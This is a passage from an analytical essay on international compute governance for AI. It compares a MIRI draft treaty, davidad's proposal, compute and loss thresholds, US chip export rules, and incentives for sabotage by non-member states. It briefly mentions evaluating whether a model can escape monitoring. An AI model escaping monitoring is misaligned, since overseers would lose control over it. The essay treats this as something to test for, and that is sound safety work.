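| Chips | Left for later work | No more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites |
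| States that refuse | Not covered | Export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |

Under the draft's strict limits, nobody could train a model equal to DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, though existing models could stay in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

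The chip limit matches the upper threshold quite well. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. At half their peak 16-bit speed, they would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is long enough for somebody to notice the run. They could reach 10²² in about two weeks, so for smaller runs the coalition would have to rely on developers to ask for approval.

Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and espionage. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. They would also interview AI researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work.

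The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, which could admit other states with power or special leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. They suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as inducements. If these failed, the coalition would cut off chips and chip-making equipment, then apply sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" a non-member's AI work by other means, which the draft compares to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements.

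This severity follows from their estimates of how quickly others would catch up. They thought that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The OAA takes ten years in Dalrymple's model, so his coalition would have to keep others from catching up for several times as long. It would need similar measures or something equally effective.

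### Whether compute limits still work

Regulators like compute thresholds for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is related to a model's capabilities and risks, and that developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. The paper recommends using it as a first filter for models that deserve closer attention, but warns against relying on it alone. davidad's Frontier threshold is such a filter, while his Horizon threshold relies more heavily on compute because it is supposed to keep dangerous models from being built.

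Evidence from December 2026 makes that harder. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, which makes the proposal more credible.

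The table gives the number of H100s that would reach each limit in 90 days at half their peak 16-bit speed, and their cost at the price in the MIRI draft.

| Limit | Who uses or proposes it | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Anthropic's earlier starting point | 26,000 | $810 million |
| 10²⁵ | Anthropic since June 2026 | 2,600 | $81 million |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft, ban | 260 | $8 million |
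| 10²² | MIRI draft, monitoring | 3 | Under $100,000 |

A coalition could probably find nearly everyone who owns 26,000 of these chips, but finding everyone who owns 260 would be more like policing than arms control. It would extend to universities and medium-sized companies in countries whose governments had never considered themselves part of an AI race.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if newer methods made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it, and more to match its successor. Another commenter thought the main effect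 would be to make secret projects easier and so shorten any pause. Both replies seem right. A limit can still hold back the best models today, but the margin is smaller than people had assumed.

The larger problem is that the OAA's compute limits may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, within seven years 16 H100s could do in 90 days what now takes 10²⁶ operations. After ten years, a single H100 could do it in about 40 days. The limits would then fail before the OAA's ten-year route was complete, and long before the end of a mandate lasting decades. The estimate may not hold for that long, but progress can also come in jumps. According to the same source, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

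davidad's schedule runs in the wrong direction for this. Suppose the thresholds rose by 0.1 per cent a day, which is 44 per cent a year. With a threefold gain in efficiency, developers could legally train models with more than four times as much effective computing each year. To hold capabilities steady, the thresholds would have to fall by about 0.3 per cent every day. The expert board could vote for that, but its members would be voting again and again to tighten limits on countries that had planned around a published increase. davidad wanted to smooth progress rather than freeze it, so some growth is intended. Growth by a factor of four a year for a decade presumably is not.

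The MIRI draft addresses the problem of falling thresholds by restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous. This is the most direct response to the problem but also the most intrusive, because a non-member would have to let foreign inspectors question its scientists as well as count its chips.

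Limits could also be set on something other than operations. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better loss. A limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

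Anthropic would test a finished model's capabilities, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much it contributes to building its successors. Anthropic would also give independent evaluators access to the labs. This suits companies that cooperate, but a coalition can't test a model it doesn't know about, though it can look for a building full of chips. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that other simple filters, such as the number of users or the money spent, track performance even worse than compute does.

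In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable, rather than the size of individual runs. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and just over half of the company's computing serves customers. Companies would log every job, and with extra safeguards auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. The limit wouldn't need to fall each time someone published a better training method, but efficiency gains would still make the permitted research more productive. An outsider who refuses inspection also won't keep honest logs.

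### Reaching outsiders through their chips

A coalition can control what a country buys without that country's signature. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said a new rule in November 2026 was meant to stop them from getting round the restrictions this way.

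Since 19 November, suppliers anywhere in the world have needed an American licence to provide advanced chips they know will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule, detailed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), still applies if the owner resells the chips or starts serving Chinese customers later, and it covers chips inside foreign-made equipment. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

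The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 H100s. At half speed, these could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month and 10²⁵ in about ten months, but 10²⁶ would take more than eight years. The rule could slow the largest Chinese projects while still allowing runs that the MIRI draft would ban. Linked data centres count as one, but a company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected ones.

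One encouraging fact for the OAA is that whoever controls the supply of chips can have considerable influence inside countries that stay out of the coalition. A Malaysian data centre, for example, has to take account of American rules about its Chinese customers, although neither Malaysia nor China agreed to them.

The rule gives less reason for optimism about speed, since the United States took four years to close an obvious gap in its own controls. It also depends on what suppliers know about their customers, works only while other countries need American technology, and does little about chips already running elsewhere. It formally withdrew most of an earlier framework that had put controls on model weights, so it doesn't help against models that people can copy.

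The American rule also has a different purpose from davidad's. It restricts customers by nationality and puts no limit on what American companies may train. A Chinese official could reasonably see it as an attempt to win the race. If the United States later proposed global thresholds on safety grounds, the official would have good reason to suspect that motive again.

### Consent, free-riding and the temptation to strike first

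The simplest objection is that outsiders would live under rules they never accepted. The usual reply is that they already face a danger without having consented to it. If one company's mistake could kill everyone, people in every country have a claim to stop it, much as neighbours may stop a man from storing explosives in his flat. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument, and consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction more than enough reason to act.

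This is a good argument for the first demand, but it doesn't cover the other two. Stopping a neighbour from storing explosives doesn't entitle anyone to rebuild the street. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem because its coalition would build nothing. It can also answer the charge of authoritarianism by pointing out that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of a superintelligence. The OAA's members can't say this so easily, since they would have such a system themselves. Their best answer is a specification that protects outsiders, a time limit, and a real place in the bargaining for anyone who asks. The last matters most, because the members could weaken the other two.

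Some states might prefer to stay out, since protection from catastrophe reaches every country, including those that contributed nothing to it. The coalition could tolerate this free-riding from a small state that observes the thresholds, because it does little harm. A state that sells unmonitored computing is a bigger problem. As more countries accept inspection, developers who want to avoid it will pay more to use the remaining havens, which increases the reward for staying out. The best response is to make membership a condition for things the coalition can withhold, such as new chips, access to strong models and a vote. Rules that apply to chips wherever they go, like the American one, also make havens harder to set up.

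A hostile state could try to sabotage the system before it was switched on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country outside the coalition expects its position to be worth 30 if it lets the deployment go ahead. Successful sabotage would restore the old race, worth 40, and failed sabotage would bring retaliation, leaving it with 10. It would expect to gain from an attack if it thought the chance of success was better than two in three. If the coalition could credibly promise it 37 instead of 30, the chance would have to be better than nine in ten.

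Generosity to outsiders is therefore partly self-defence. davidad's own precautions are meant to prevent theft of the AI. He would have the data centre erase its secrets automatically if anyone broke in. That removes one reason to attack, but it would not deter someone who only wants to destroy the AI.

Coalition members would also be tempted to act on weak evidence if an outsider could go from breaking the limits to building something dangerous within months. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft leaves this interval short because it lets existing chips stay in use. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but everyone who uses AI would lose a great deal. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

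*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes moving most frontier computing into a few secure facilities under an international organisation, while individual states keep the means to intervene. Their options would range from collective off-switches to unilateral action in extreme cases. The intermediate steps should make war less likely, because a worried government could stop a suspicious training run without bombing the facility. The arrangement would also protect non-members from the organisation itself, if they were among the states able to use the switches. But each additional state with that power adds to the risk that one might use it by mistake or to extract a concession.
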